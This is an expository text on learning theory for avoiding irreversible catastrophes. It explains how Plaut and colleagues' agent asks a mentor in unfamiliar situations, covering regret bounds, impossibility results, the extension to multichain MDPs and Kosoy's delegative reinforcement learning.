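By the chain rule of probability, the agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs in those rounds, whether or not the risks in different rounds are independent. Even tiny risks matter over many rounds. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk in each of a million rounds has a 37 percent chance of surviving them all.

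The agent never sees its payoffs. If a patient sent home stays healthy, the hospital still doesn't know whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. Plaut and colleagues grant that an agent might sometimes notice a close call, but they consider it unrealistic for the agent to observe the exact risk. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor, and each answer gives it less information than in the earlier models, where one answer was enough to compute the loss of every filter. Here an answer shows which action the mentor prefers, but not how dangerous the other one is.

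### Why the total regret has to vanish

The benchmark is the mentor, who follows a fixed policy π and may be imperfect. Plaut and colleagues measure the gap in two ways, both on the inputs that the agent actually encounters:

multiplicative regret = expected value of ln(product of the mentor's payoffs) − ln(product of the agent's payoffs),

additive regret = expected value of (sum of the mentor's payoffs) − (sum of the agent's payoffs).

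For example, a mentor with a risk of one in ten million per round has a 90 percent chance of surviving a million rounds. If the agent runs twice that risk, its chance is 82 percent, and both kinds of regret are about 0.1. The two kinds differ when a single round is very dangerous. If the mentor's action is perfectly safe and the agent's has a payoff of 0.01, that round adds 0.99 to the additive regret and 4.6 to the multiplicative regret. If the agent's payoff is zero, the multiplicative regret is infinite, so bounds on it usually assume that payoffs stay above some positive minimum. If the mentor's action is at least as safe as the agent's in every round, the additive regret never exceeds the multiplicative regret. In their follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues interpret additive regret as the total amount of irreversible damage, which suits cases where the agent can do harm more than once.

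Sublinear regret is too weak a goal in this model. A regret of √T would be excellent for Hedge, but over a million rounds it comes to 1,000. If the mentor is perfectly safe, a multiplicative regret of 1,000 means a survival chance of e^(−1000). Even a constant regret of 1 gives a survival chance of only 37 percent, however long the horizon. The total regret, not just its average per round, has to go to zero as T grows, a property called subconstant regret.

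Total regret can be smaller over a longer horizon because the agent knows the number of rounds, T, in advance and can be more careful from the first round when T is larger. Within a single run, regret still never falls if the mentor is optimal. Suppose the total regret is T^(−1/4). Over a million rounds, the total is about 0.03, which allows an average extra risk of about 3 in 100 million per round. Over 100 million rounds, the total is 0.01, which allows only 1 in 10 billion per round.

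In an earlier model, regret grows with T, but the learner is still safe because it starts with information about the risks. In *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a forum post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, the learner can turn any round into an exploration step, in which it sees the reward and risk of its action without suffering the consequences. A catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ, where τ may be as small as 10⁻²⁰. Regret and the number of exploration steps are both of order T^(5/6), or 100,000 at a million rounds. The learner is initially given an overestimate of how often it should check each action, and together these estimates are too high by at most a constant factor. With the post's parameters, it always explores if the risk exceeds 10⁻¹⁹, so a million real decisions carry a total risk of at most 10⁻¹³. The agent of Plaut and colleagues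 gets no such estimates and must infer from the mentor's earlier answers when it is in danger.

### Local generalization

For this to be possible, an answer about one input has to reveal something about others. Local generalization is the assumption that there is a constant L > 0 such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every round t,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Both payoffs are for the same input x, the first for the mentor's action at x and the second for the action the mentor would take at x′. Copying an answer from a similar case is therefore nearly as safe as asking again.

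Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays that are alike except that one is 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, an agent that treats the second patient as the doctor treated the first changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. The doctor may well decide differently in the two cases, but then both decisions must be almost equally safe for the second patient.

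The local generalization assumption fails if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm and the input records only the width of the spot. Plaut and colleagues reply that two spots on either side of 3 mm are then not really similar, and a better encoding would place them far apart. Their algorithm needs only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant input it has asked about, not the encoding itself or the value of L. This is still a demanding requirement, since it amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector remains an open problem, and it is unclear whether existing detectors measure distance in a space where local generalization holds.

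Local generalization with constant 2L follows from a more common assumption, Lipschitz continuity, if the mentor always picks the safest action. Lipschitz continuity means that the payoff of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. At x′, the mentor's action is at least as safe as the one it would take at x. Moving from x′ to x changes the payoff of each action by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, so if the agent copies the mentor's x′ action at x, its payoff is at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖ lower than that of the action the mentor would take there.

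### A world in which the agent has to guess

Local generalization makes it harder to prove that an agent must fail. In standard online learning, an adversary can choose every answer by a coin toss, but here the answers about nearby inputs limit how bad a wrong guess can be. Plaut and colleagues still construct a world in which a few questions are not enough.

Let the inputs be independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, and let L be at most 1. Divide the interval into f sections of equal length and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other has a payoff of

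1 − L · (distance from x to the nearest edge of its section).

A wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its payoff is 1 − L/(2f). On average it adds a risk of L/(4f). Any input at which the mentor would act differently lies beyond an edge, so the local generalization assumption holds, and the wrong action is as dangerous as that assumption allows. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action in one section doesn't constrain the safe action in the next, so a question reveals the safe action only in its own section.

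Let Q be the expected number of questions in the worst case, so Q is at most k for an agent that keeps to its budget. At least f − Q sections then get no question on average, and there the agent can only guess. If f is much larger than Q, it is wrong in about half of all rounds, and its regret is about

(T/2) · L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

### Choosing the number of sections

More sections leave the agent ignorant in more places but make each mistake less dangerous. With f = T, the estimate is L/8 at every horizon, so it shows only that regret can't vanish. With f no larger than Q, the agent may be able to ask once in every section and never guess. Plaut and colleagues choose the geometric mean of the two, f = √(QT). The share of sections with a question is then at most √(Q/T), which goes to zero if Q is sublinear, and the regret is about

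LT / (8√(QT)) = (L/8) · √(T/Q).

The theorem states that the worst-case regret, whether multiplicative or additive, is at least of order L√(T/(Q + 1)). The 1 in the denominator keeps the bound defined for an agent that never asks.

In the running case with L = 1, there are 100,000 sections, and the 10,000 questions cover at most a tenth of them. The agent makes about 500,000 mistakes, with an average risk of 2.5 in a million per mistake. Its regret is about 1.25, so it survives with probability e^(−1.25), or 29 percent, while the mentor is certain to survive. With 100 questions, the regret is about 12.5 and the agent's chance of survival is about one in 270,000.

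A larger budget doesn't help if the horizon grows faster. The moderation platform's rule of asking T^(2/3) questions allows 100 million in a trillion rounds. Since the estimate depends only on T/Q, the regret is again 12.5. To keep the regret from growing, the agent has to ask in a fixed share of the rounds forever.

These figures come from an approximation that ignores the sections with a question. The formal proof must also allow for unlucky draws of the inputs and the coins, and its constant is 1/256 instead of 1/8. With that constant, the regret at 10,000 questions would be only 0.04, so the theorem is more informative for long horizons than for this one.

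The same construction is more damaging with fewer sections. If f = 2Q, at least half the sections get no question, so the agent makes about T/4 mistakes with an average risk of L/(8Q) each. The regret is then about LT/(32Q), which grows in proportion to T/Q instead of its square root. The following table compares the two choices for T = 1,000,000 and L = 1.

| Questions | Regret, √(QT) sections | Survival | Regret, 2Q sections | Survival |
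|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 12.5 | 1 in 270,000 | 312 | below 10⁻¹³⁵ |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2% | 31 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 29% | 3.1 | 4% |

No construction on this interval can force additive regret to grow faster than T/Q, because an agent can divide the interval into Q equal sections, ask the first time an input falls in each section, and copy that answer for later inputs in the same section. By local generalization, each copied answer adds a risk of at most L/Q, so the total is at most LT/Q.

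### A mentor that never fails

The mentor's payoff is always 1 in this world, so the mentor is perfectly safe. As a corollary, any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions still has a worst-case chance of survival that goes to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues write in their abstract that any algorithm either queries "at a linear rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe".

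The corollary needs an extra step, because a few terrible runs could make the expected regret large while most runs go well. Plaut and colleagues therefore prove that the sum of the agent's risks, S, exceeds a growing threshold with probability approaching 1. Since 1 − r is at most e^(−r) for any risk r, the agent's chance of survival is at most e^(−S). The argument averages over all the coin tosses, so at least one fixed set of results must be as bad as the average.

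The environment does not react to the agent. Its inputs are random and its payoffs follow the same rule in every round, so making it smoother or less hostile would not prevent the agent's failure.

Seeing the payoffs would help the agent. In the running case with 100,000 sections, about ten inputs fall in each, and the agent could switch actions in a section once it saw a payoff below 1. It would then make about 50,000 mistakes instead of 500,000, and its regret would fall from 1.25 to about 0.125. But it would have to detect that an action's chance of avoiding catastrophe was 0.9999975 rather than 1, and no hospital could measure that difference from a single patient.

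### When the mentor's policy is simple

The construction depends on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. With 100,000 independent coin tosses, a doctor would switch between ordering a biopsy and sending the patient home about 50,000 times as the input rises from 0 to 1. The class of all such policies has VC dimension f, which is 100,000 here and grows without limit as T increases. So the theorem doesn't rule out success when the mentor's policy comes from a class of fixed dimension, such as thresholds on the size of a spot.

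However, a simple class is not enough by itself. In their second impossibility result, Plaut and colleagues drop local generalization and let the mentor take action 1 on a single interval and action 0 everywhere else. This class has VC dimension 2 and the inputs are again independent and uniform, so the class is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. The payoff is 1 if the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise, so the first mistake is fatal.

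In the proof, the mentor's interval lies in one of √(QT) sections, chosen at random. In the running case there are 100,000 sections, and the agent has at most a 10 percent chance of finding the right one with 10,000 questions. If it doesn't, about ten of the million inputs will fall in that section, and the chance that none does is below 1 in 20,000. If the agent always takes action 0 where it hasn't asked, the first of these inputs is fatal. Trying action 1 in a section where it hasn't asked is also fatal, unless that section happens to be the right one out of at least 90,000. The agent's chance of survival is therefore only about 10 percent, or about 1 percent with 100 questions. As T grows, this chance goes to zero for any sublinear number of questions.

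The same problem is trivial when judged by average regret, because an agent that always takes action 0 makes about ten mistakes in a million rounds without asking anything. Local generalization would make those mistakes much less dangerous. With L = 1 and sections this narrow, a mistake could add a risk of at most 1 in 200,000.

Some assumption has to connect the inputs the agent has asked about with those it hasn't. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference as an alternative to local generalization, but avoid it because it is often intractable in complex environments. Their algorithm assumes local generalization and a mentor policy from a learnable class. Under these assumptions, both its total regret and its rate of questions go to zero.

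## Asking in unfamiliar situations

Copying the mentor's action from a similar case carries only a small risk each time, but these risks add up over a million rounds. An agent that learns to predict the mentor makes few mistakes, but a single one can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues combine the two methods. Their agent normally follows its own prediction, but it asks for help if it has no record of the mentor taking the predicted action in a similar case.

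One version of this algorithm appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, and a more general one in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### The algorithm

The agent has a default learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, and a list of inputs that the agent has asked about, each with the mentor's action. The designer chooses a distance ε and an average number k of random questions in advance. In the 2026 version, each round runs as follows.

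1. The default learner sees the input x and proposes an action. It also flips a coin that comes up heads with probability k/T.
2. The agent looks through its list for inputs where the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the one closest to x.
3. If that input is more than ε away, or if there is no such input, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds x to the list.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. If the coin came up heads, it also asks the mentor, but it changes neither its action nor its list.
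5. If the coin came up heads, the default learner updates its predictions with the mentor's answer, whether the agent was in step 3 or step 4.

In step 2, a listed input doesn't count if the mentor took a different action there, however close the input is, because it is no evidence that the proposed action is safe.

The default learner uses an answer from step 3 only if the coin also came up heads. This is because its mistake bound comes from the conversion for random asking, which requires the answers to be a fair sample of all rounds, and answers from unfamiliar cases are not.

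Any learner that chooses its action before seeing the answer can serve as the default. For smooth adversaries, Plaut and colleagues use Hedge on a finite list of policies. For every policy in the original class, the list contains one that differs from it with probability at most 1/T under the baseline distribution. The learning rate is 1, so each policy that contradicts the answer to a random query loses 63 percent of its weight before rescaling. Such large updates are possible because one policy on the list is almost always right.

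### Seven rounds with a threshold mentor

Suppose the input is the size of a spot on an X-ray, scaled between 0 and 1, and the doctor orders a biopsy if the size is at least 0.6. The agent knows that the doctor uses a threshold, but not which one. Let ε = 0.1. The default learner places the threshold in the middle of the range that the answers to its random questions have not ruled out, so it starts at 0.5. The coin comes up heads only in round 6.

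| Round | Input | Proposal | Closest listed input with that action | Does the agent ask? | Doctor's choice | Action taken |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | home | none | yes | home | home |
| 2 | 0.37 | home | 0.30 | no | home | home |
| 3 | 0.57 | biopsy | none | yes | home | home |
| 4 | 0.55 | biopsy | none | yes | home | home |
| 5 | 0.62 | biopsy | none | yes | biopsy | biopsy |
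| 6 | 0.58 | biopsy | 0.62 | yes, for learning | home | biopsy |
| 7 | 0.65 | home | 0.57 | no | biopsy | home |

In round 3 the default learner wrongly proposes a biopsy. The agent has no record of the doctor ordering one, so it asks and avoids the mistake. The input in round 4 is almost the same. The default learner has learned nothing from round 3 and proposes a biopsy again, so the agent asks again.

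By round 6 the list contains a biopsy at 0.62, only 0.04 away, and the agent orders a biopsy that the doctor would not have ordered. By local generalization, this lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.04 · L. The default learner infers from the random answer that the threshold lies above 0.58 and moves its guess to 0.79, so it proposes sending the next patient home, although the doctor would have ordered a biopsy. The closest case with that action is 0.08 away, so the agent doesn't ask, and the patient bears an extra risk of at most 0.08 · L.

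The default learner was wrong in four of the seven rounds, and two of these mistakes reached a patient.

### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

The proof multiplies the number of wrong proposals by the largest possible cost of following one.

The first factor comes from the default learner. The mentor's policy belongs to the class and predicts the mentor without error, so the learner's regret in predicting the mentor equals its expected number of wrong proposals. R denotes the bound on this number.

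One difficulty is that the agent sometimes overrides the default learner, and the environment may react to what the agent does. Plaut and colleagues therefore give the default learner a simulated history in which the agent carried out all the learner's proposals. This history and the mentor's policy together determine when the agent actually asked and what it did. The environment's reactions are therefore a function of the simulated history. This means the default learner faces an ordinary adversary, and the bound R holds for every such adversary.

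The second factor comes from the distance check. If the agent follows a proposal, there is an input x′ on its list, at most ε from x, where the mentor took the proposed action. By local generalization, the agent's payoff is at most Lε lower than the mentor's. A correct proposal costs nothing, and neither does a question, so

additive regret ≤ Lε · R.

For the multiplicative version, suppose every payoff is at least μ₀ > 0. Each mistake then adds at most ln(1 + Lε/μ₀) ≤ Lε/μ₀ to the regret, so the mistakes together add at most LεR/μ₀.

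For example, suppose the mentor's threshold is one of a million evenly spaced values, so the Littlestone dimension is about 20, and L = 1. With about 31,600 random questions in a million rounds, the default learner makes at most about 632 wrong proposals. If the agent followed every proposal, each wrong one could be fatal. If it had no default learner and copied the nearest answer within a distance of 0.001, it could run a risk of 0.001 in every round, for a total of 1,000. If it uses both parts, its total risk is at most about 632 × 0.001, or 0.63.

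The same product shows why the algorithm needs the realizable case. If no policy in the class is perfect, the general regret bound is of order √T even with full feedback, so ε would have to be much smaller than 1/√T for the product to vanish. Covering an n-dimensional space with listed inputs at that distance takes more than T^(n/2) questions, which is at least T when n ≥ 2.

### Counting the questions

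The coin accounts for k questions on average. One might bound the number of other questions by arguing that the agent asks them only about inputs more than ε from all earlier ones, and that only a limited number of such inputs fit into the space. A set of points that are all more than ε apart is called an ε-packing. If D is the largest distance between any two inputs, an ε-packing contains at most on the order of (D/ε)^n points.

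But as Plaut and colleagues point out in the 2025 version, the points on the agent's list don't have to form a packing. In the example, the agent asked about 0.57 and then about 0.55. As long as the default learner wrongly proposes a biopsy for such spots, the agent will keep asking about them, because the doctor's answers never add a nearby spot marked for biopsy to the list.

The proof therefore divides these questions into two groups. Questions asked when the proposal was wrong fall in rounds already counted in R, so there are at most R of them on average.

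A packing argument works for each action separately when the default learner proposed the right action. Among the inputs the agent asked about in these cases, any two with the same action must be more than ε apart. If they were within ε, the first would already have been on the list with the right action when the second arrived, so the agent would not have asked about the second. Inputs with different actions can still be arbitrarily close, such as 0.599 and 0.601.

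Adding up the three groups gives

questions ≤ k + R + (number of actions) · (D/ε)^n,

up to a constant in the last term that depends on n. In the threshold example, at most 1,000 points between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.001 apart, so the total is at most 31,600 + 632 + 2 × 1,000, or about 34,300.

### The theorems

The product and the sum together are Theorem 5 of the 2026 version, which holds for any ε and any suitable default learner. Theorem 6 inserts the learner for the realizable case, for which R is of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ), and sets

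k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

Up to constants, the result for two actions is

additive regret ≤ L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[D^n]).

The multiplicative regret has the same bound divided by μ₀. Against an unrestricted adversary, the term 1/σ disappears.

For fixed d, σ and D, the total regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero as T grows. In the threshold example, going from a million rounds to 100 million lowers the bound on the total regret from 0.63 to 0.2 and the share of rounds with a question from 3.4 percent to about 1 percent. There are more wrong proposals over the longer horizon, up to 2,000, but each adds at most a tenth as much regret.

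The bounds are consistent with the impossibility result for complicated mentors, because in that construction d is so large that the bound on wrong proposals exceeds the number of rounds.

The agent never observes payoffs, so a single run satisfies the bounds for every payoff function that meets the local generalization assumption. For example, a hospital could apply the bounds separately to deaths and to permanent injuries without telling the agent about either.

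The input space can be unbounded, but the inputs must not spread out too quickly. If every new patient is far from all earlier ones, the agent is safe only because it asks about every patient. In that case, the term E[D^n] makes the bound on the number of questions no longer sublinear.

Both versions need the horizon T as an input, though Plaut and colleagues write that the standard doubling trick removes this requirement. Restarting the algorithm in epochs of doubling length keeps the number of questions sublinear, but it can't make the total regret go to zero. The regret bound is largest for the first epoch, and later epochs can only add to the total, whereas ordinary regret grows with the length of an epoch, so the last epoch contributes the most. In one dimension, ignoring logarithms, each epoch's bound is about 84 percent of the previous one's, so the sum approaches 6.3 times the first.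 A long first epoch makes this sum small, but the sum doesn't shrink as the agent keeps running.

### How the 2025 version differs

The 2025 version has the same two parts, but its default learner is always a form of Hedge whose random questions work as best-action queries. If the coin comes up heads, the learner sees the answer before choosing a policy and adopts one with the smallest error for that round. Plaut and colleagues bound the number of wrong proposals using Russo and colleagues' T² ln N / k² bound, where N is now the number of policies. They argue that the bound also holds when the environment reacts to the agent, because each coin flip is independent of everything before it.

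This bound applies to any losses, so it doesn't improve when the list includes a nearly perfect policy. To limit the wrong proposals to m, the learner needs on the order of T/√m random questions. With the realizable bound in the 2026 version, on the order of T/m are enough. For a million rounds and 100 wrong proposals, that is 100,000 questions compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

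The two papers also use different distances, so their final exponents are not directly comparable. The last column of the table applies Theorem 5 with the distance from the 2025 version. All entries leave out constants and logarithms.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version, Theorem 6 | 2026 version, 2025 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ε | T^(−2/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(n+1)) | T^(−2/(2n+1)) |
| Random questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(2n/(2n+1)) |
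| Wrong proposals | T^(1/(2n+1)) | T^(1/(2n+2)) | T^(1/(2n+1)) |
| Total regret | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^(−1/(2n+1)) |
| All questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(2n/(2n+1)) |

As published, the 2026 version asks fewer questions than the 2025 version, but its regret falls slightly more slowly. If both versions use the same distance, their regret exponents are equal, and the better mistake bound lowers the query exponent from (4n+1)/(4n+2) to 2n/(2n+1). In one dimension, the query bound falls from T^(5/6) to T^(2/3).

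The last column is also better than Theorem 6 in both regret and number of questions, so the published parameters are not the best for this algorithm. In the threshold example, 10,000 random questions and a distance of 0.0001 give at most 2,000 wrong proposals and a total regret of at most 0.2, compared with 0.63. The total number of questions is at most 32,000, compared with 34,300 earlier.

The versions also handle more than two actions differently. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues ran a full copy of the agent for each action, each with its own distance check. If every copy predicts that its action is not the mentor's, the published pseudocode picks an arbitrary action, and the proof's bound on the loss from a mistake doesn't cover that case. The agent could ask the mentor instead, which would add no more questions than there are mistakes, because at least one copy must be wrong whenever this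 happens. The 2026 version avoids the problem by combining the copies into a single default learner and applying the distance check to the action the agent is about to take.

### Thresholds against an unrestricted adversary

Thresholds with unlimited precision have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorems cover them only when the adversary is smooth. Plaut and colleagues show in an appendix to the 2025 version that the agent can also handle an unrestricted adversary if inputs are one-dimensional and the mentor's action changes only a few times along the line.

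The algorithm divides the line into buckets of length 1/g. It asks the mentor once in each bucket and reuses the answer for later inputs in that bucket. After T/g rounds in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks once in each half.

With a threshold mentor, the agent can make mistakes only in a bucket that contains the threshold. There is one such bucket at each level of splitting, and the agent uses it for at most T/g rounds. Each mistake costs at most L times the bucket's length, which halves from one level to the next. The total is therefore at most

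(T/g) · (L/g) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g².

Each split requires T/g rounds, so there are at most g splits, and each creates two buckets. Including the original buckets, this gives at most (D + 4)g questions.

For inputs between 0 and 1, a budget of 10,000 questions allows g = 2,000. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the regret is then at most 0.5. With 100,000 questions, it is at most 0.005. The adversary can still cause many mistakes, but they must fall closer and closer to the threshold, where they do little harm.

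Unlike the main algorithm, this one requires each input's position on the line. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is manageable against an unrestricted adversary.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. The mentor must also always give the same answer to the same input. This condition fails if two doctors with different thresholds take turns as the mentor, or if a single doctor becomes more cautious over the years or looks at a medical history that the agent can't see.

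If the mentor is consistent but even the best policy in the class differs slightly from the mentor's, a single mistake still adds at most Lε to the regret, because the proof of that bound doesn't use the class. But the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the doctor on one X-ray in 1,000. Even a default learner that always followed this policy would make 1,000 wrong proposals in a million rounds. At L = 1 and ε = 0.001, these could add up to a regret of 1.

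Plaut and colleagues say that online learning typically assumes the learner knows the class of rules, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, by Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, studies learners without this knowledge. The learner can access the class only by calling a routine. One version of the routine returns a rule with the smallest loss on a chosen set of inputs, and another reports whether any rule fits them all. The paper counts these calls as well as mistakes. Its model does not include irreparable errors.

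The agent also has to measure distances exactly. The theorems hold without the agent knowing L or the encoding, since the algorithm takes neither as input. Plaut and colleagues also argue that recognizing an unfamiliar case is easier than constructing a good encoding, but they don't prove this. The agent can run without knowing L, but a hospital that doesn't know L can't tell whether the bound on its total risk is 0.001 or 10.

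The proof still works, with different constants, if the measured distance is always within a factor of two of the true one, because a mistake then adds at most 2Lε to the regret. A fixed error e is worse, because a mistake can then add L(ε + e), which does not go to zero as ε shrinks. The bound on the number of wrong proposals grows with T, so the bound on total regret would grow too. The detector therefore has to become more precise as the horizon gets longer. If the detector occasionally mistakes a completely new case for a familiar one, there is no longer any limit on the regret from that mistake.

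Computation is another obstacle. The concrete algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on its finite list, and the general bound on the list's length is (41T)^d. For a million rounds, 500,000 policies are enough for thresholds with a uniform baseline distribution, but the general bound for d = 10 is about 10^76. Plaut and colleagues suggest replacing the list with existing methods that make a few calls to an optimization routine in each round. Theorem 5 holds for any default learner, so such a method could be used without a new safety proof if it made equally few mistakes in the realizable case, but they don't prove that the existing methods do.

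When inputs have many dimensions, the query exponent is close to 1, because the agent has to cover the whole space with its questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions would greatly reduce the number of questions, but they give no theorem for it. In the proof, the agent could add these records to its list, which would leave fewer unfamiliar cases, and use them to train the default learner, which would then need fewer random questions. Records from ordinary patients would help less with rare cases, where the agent would still have to ask.

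## Agents whose actions change later situations

A hospital's decision about one X-ray doesn't affect which X-ray comes next, but each turn a rover makes on another planet determines the ground it has to cross afterwards. If the rover drives into a crater it can't leave, it may take the best available action in every remaining round and still achieve nothing. The survival model can count the fall as a catastrophe, but it can't include the loss of the work the rover would otherwise have done in the rest of its mission.

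The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each round the agent is in a state s, which serves as the input, and chooses an action a. It earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the next state is random, with a distribution that depends only on s and a. In a multichain MDP, the agent may be unable to reach some states from others.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". In the first round, one action leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent doesn't know which action is which.

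Let the rewards be 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. However the agent chooses, it takes at least one of the two actions with probability 1/2 or more. If that action leads to Hell, the agent's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500,000 over a million rounds. The agent learns which action was wrong as soon as it acts, but by then the information is useless.

Kosoy (2019) makes the same point in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that receives a reward of 1 per round until it takes the wrong action, which traps it permanently. Learning algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

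Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent returns to the starting state after every episode, or that every error is recoverable. A less obvious way to avoid it is to measure regret only from the agent's current state onwards. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because no action would help it.

If the mentor knows the way to Heaven, the agent can make the right choice by asking a single question. In a longer task, the agent has to work out which of its many decisions are like this one.

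### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent which is safe enough in the survival model also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in a multichain MDP. The agent is the one that asks when it has no similar case on record, and the algorithm needs no changes. The mentor and the agent start from the same distribution of states and then go their separate ways:

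MDP regret is the expected value of the mentor's total reward minus the agent's total reward, where each total is computed over the states that the mentor or agent itself reaches.

If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, this regret is T − 1.

Local generalization now has to hold for the transitions. If the agent in state s takes the action that the mentor would take in s′, the probability of ending up in any given set of states may change by at most L · ‖s − s′‖. The proof then adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, which splits the regret into two parts:

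state part = expected value of (mentor's rewards in the mentor's states) − (rewards of the mentor's actions in the agent's states),

action part = expected value of (rewards of the mentor's actions in the agent's states) − (agent's rewards).

For the rover, the state part is the loss from being on worse ground than the operator would have reached. The action part is the loss from driving differently than the operator would on the ground where the rover is.

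Let C be a bound on the agent's additive regret in the survival model that holds for every payoff function satisfying local generalization. To bound the state part, let Δₜ be the largest difference, over all sets X of states, between the mentor's probability of being in X in round t and the agent's. The mentor and the agent start with the same state distribution, so Δ₁ = 0. After that, Δₜ can grow only when the agent's action differs from the mentor's. Its growth in round i is at most the largest expected difference, over all sets X, between the probability that the mentor's action would lead from the agent's state into X and the probability that the agent's action does.

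For any choice of sets Xᵢ, one for each round i, we can define the payoff of an action in round i as the probability that it leads into Xᵢ. In the survival model, this means treating a next state outside Xᵢ as a catastrophe. These payoffs satisfy local generalization because the transitions do. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on the choice of sets. The differences therefore add up to at most C for every choice, including the worst one, so Δₜ never exceeds C.

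Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the state part is at most C per round, or TC in total. If the rewards also satisfy local generalization, they can serve as payoffs themselves, so the action part is at most C. Altogether,

MDP regret ≤ (T + 1) · C.

Because C must hold for every payoff function, an agent can't satisfy the requirement just by avoiding harm. A rover that never moves stays out of every crater, but it earns nothing. It would fail the requirement if the payoff were the probability of reaching the site where the operator would have taken a sample.

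Local generalization of the rewards is convenient but not necessary. Without it, each round in which the agent departs from the mentor's action can cost up to 1, so the action part is at most R, the bound on wrong proposals from the default learner. The total is then R + TC. For two actions and the published parameters, the final theorem is

MDP regret ≤ L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

up to constants. The bound on the number of questions is the same as in the survival model. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko had obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable.

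The factor T is another reason why the total regret in the survival model has to vanish, because it makes the average MDP regret per round about as large as C. In the earlier threshold example, with L = 1 and about 34,300 questions in a million rounds, C was 0.63, so the agent may lose up to 63 percent of the largest possible reward. With the same parameters, the bound falls to 1 percent only at about 16 trillion rounds. No better analysis could remove the factor T in general. For example, if the agent's first action is one percentage point more likely to lead to Hell than the mentor's, the agent loses about 10,000 in reward on average over a million rounds.

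The smooth version of the theorem also requires an environment in which every action spreads the next state over a sufficiently large region. This excludes a rover in continuous terrain whose movements have exactly predictable results. For such a rover, the theorem applies only if the class of mentor policies has finite Littlestone dimension.

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier works that use outside help to bound the regret on reward in multichain MDPs, one by Maillard and co-authors (2019) and one by Kosoy. Both assume a finite number of states, so over a long enough horizon an agent could ask about every state. The bound of Maillard and co-authors grows linearly with the number of states and contains a parameter γ* that varies roughly with how harmful an irreversible action can be in the environment. The bound of Plaut and colleagues is the same for all environments that meet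 their assumptions, but its exponent on the number of rounds T approaches 1 as the number of dimensions n grows. For n = 10, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) is about 534,000 at a million rounds. An agent with finitely many states needs no measure of similarity and avoids this growth.

### Delegating to a mentor who is merely safe

Kosoy's agent starts with a list of M hypotheses and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, rather than comparing states. Each hypothesis combines a possible environment with a possible mentor policy. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so its effective horizon is T = 1/(1 − γ).

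The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take some long-run optimal action with probability greater than p. It can be arbitrarily bad in other respects. For example, if no available action destroys long-term value, a mentor that picks among all of them at random is good enough.

The rule for asking is as follows.

1. The agent divides time into intervals of about T^(1/4) rounds. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and plans to follow the policy that is optimal under it.
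2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers. If the mentor would never take the planned action under one of them, the agent asks, and the mentor acts in its place.
3. After each round it updates the probabilities and discards every hypothesis whose probability is below η, which is about T^(−1/4).

If the agent is in the middle of an interval when it discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, or asks the mentor if no action passes.

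Suppose the rover is at a fork and has two hypotheses. Under the first, the left branch is safe and the operator never turns right. Under the second, the reverse is true. The rover can't turn either way without asking. When it asks, the operator turns left, which rules out the second hypothesis, and from then on the rover can take the left branch without asking. The agent would deal with Heaven or Hell in the same way.

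Every question is informative because the surviving hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do. Kosoy proves that each question reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least order ηp on average. The initial uncertainty is ln M, so the expected number of questions is of order ln M/(ηp), which grows like T^(1/4).

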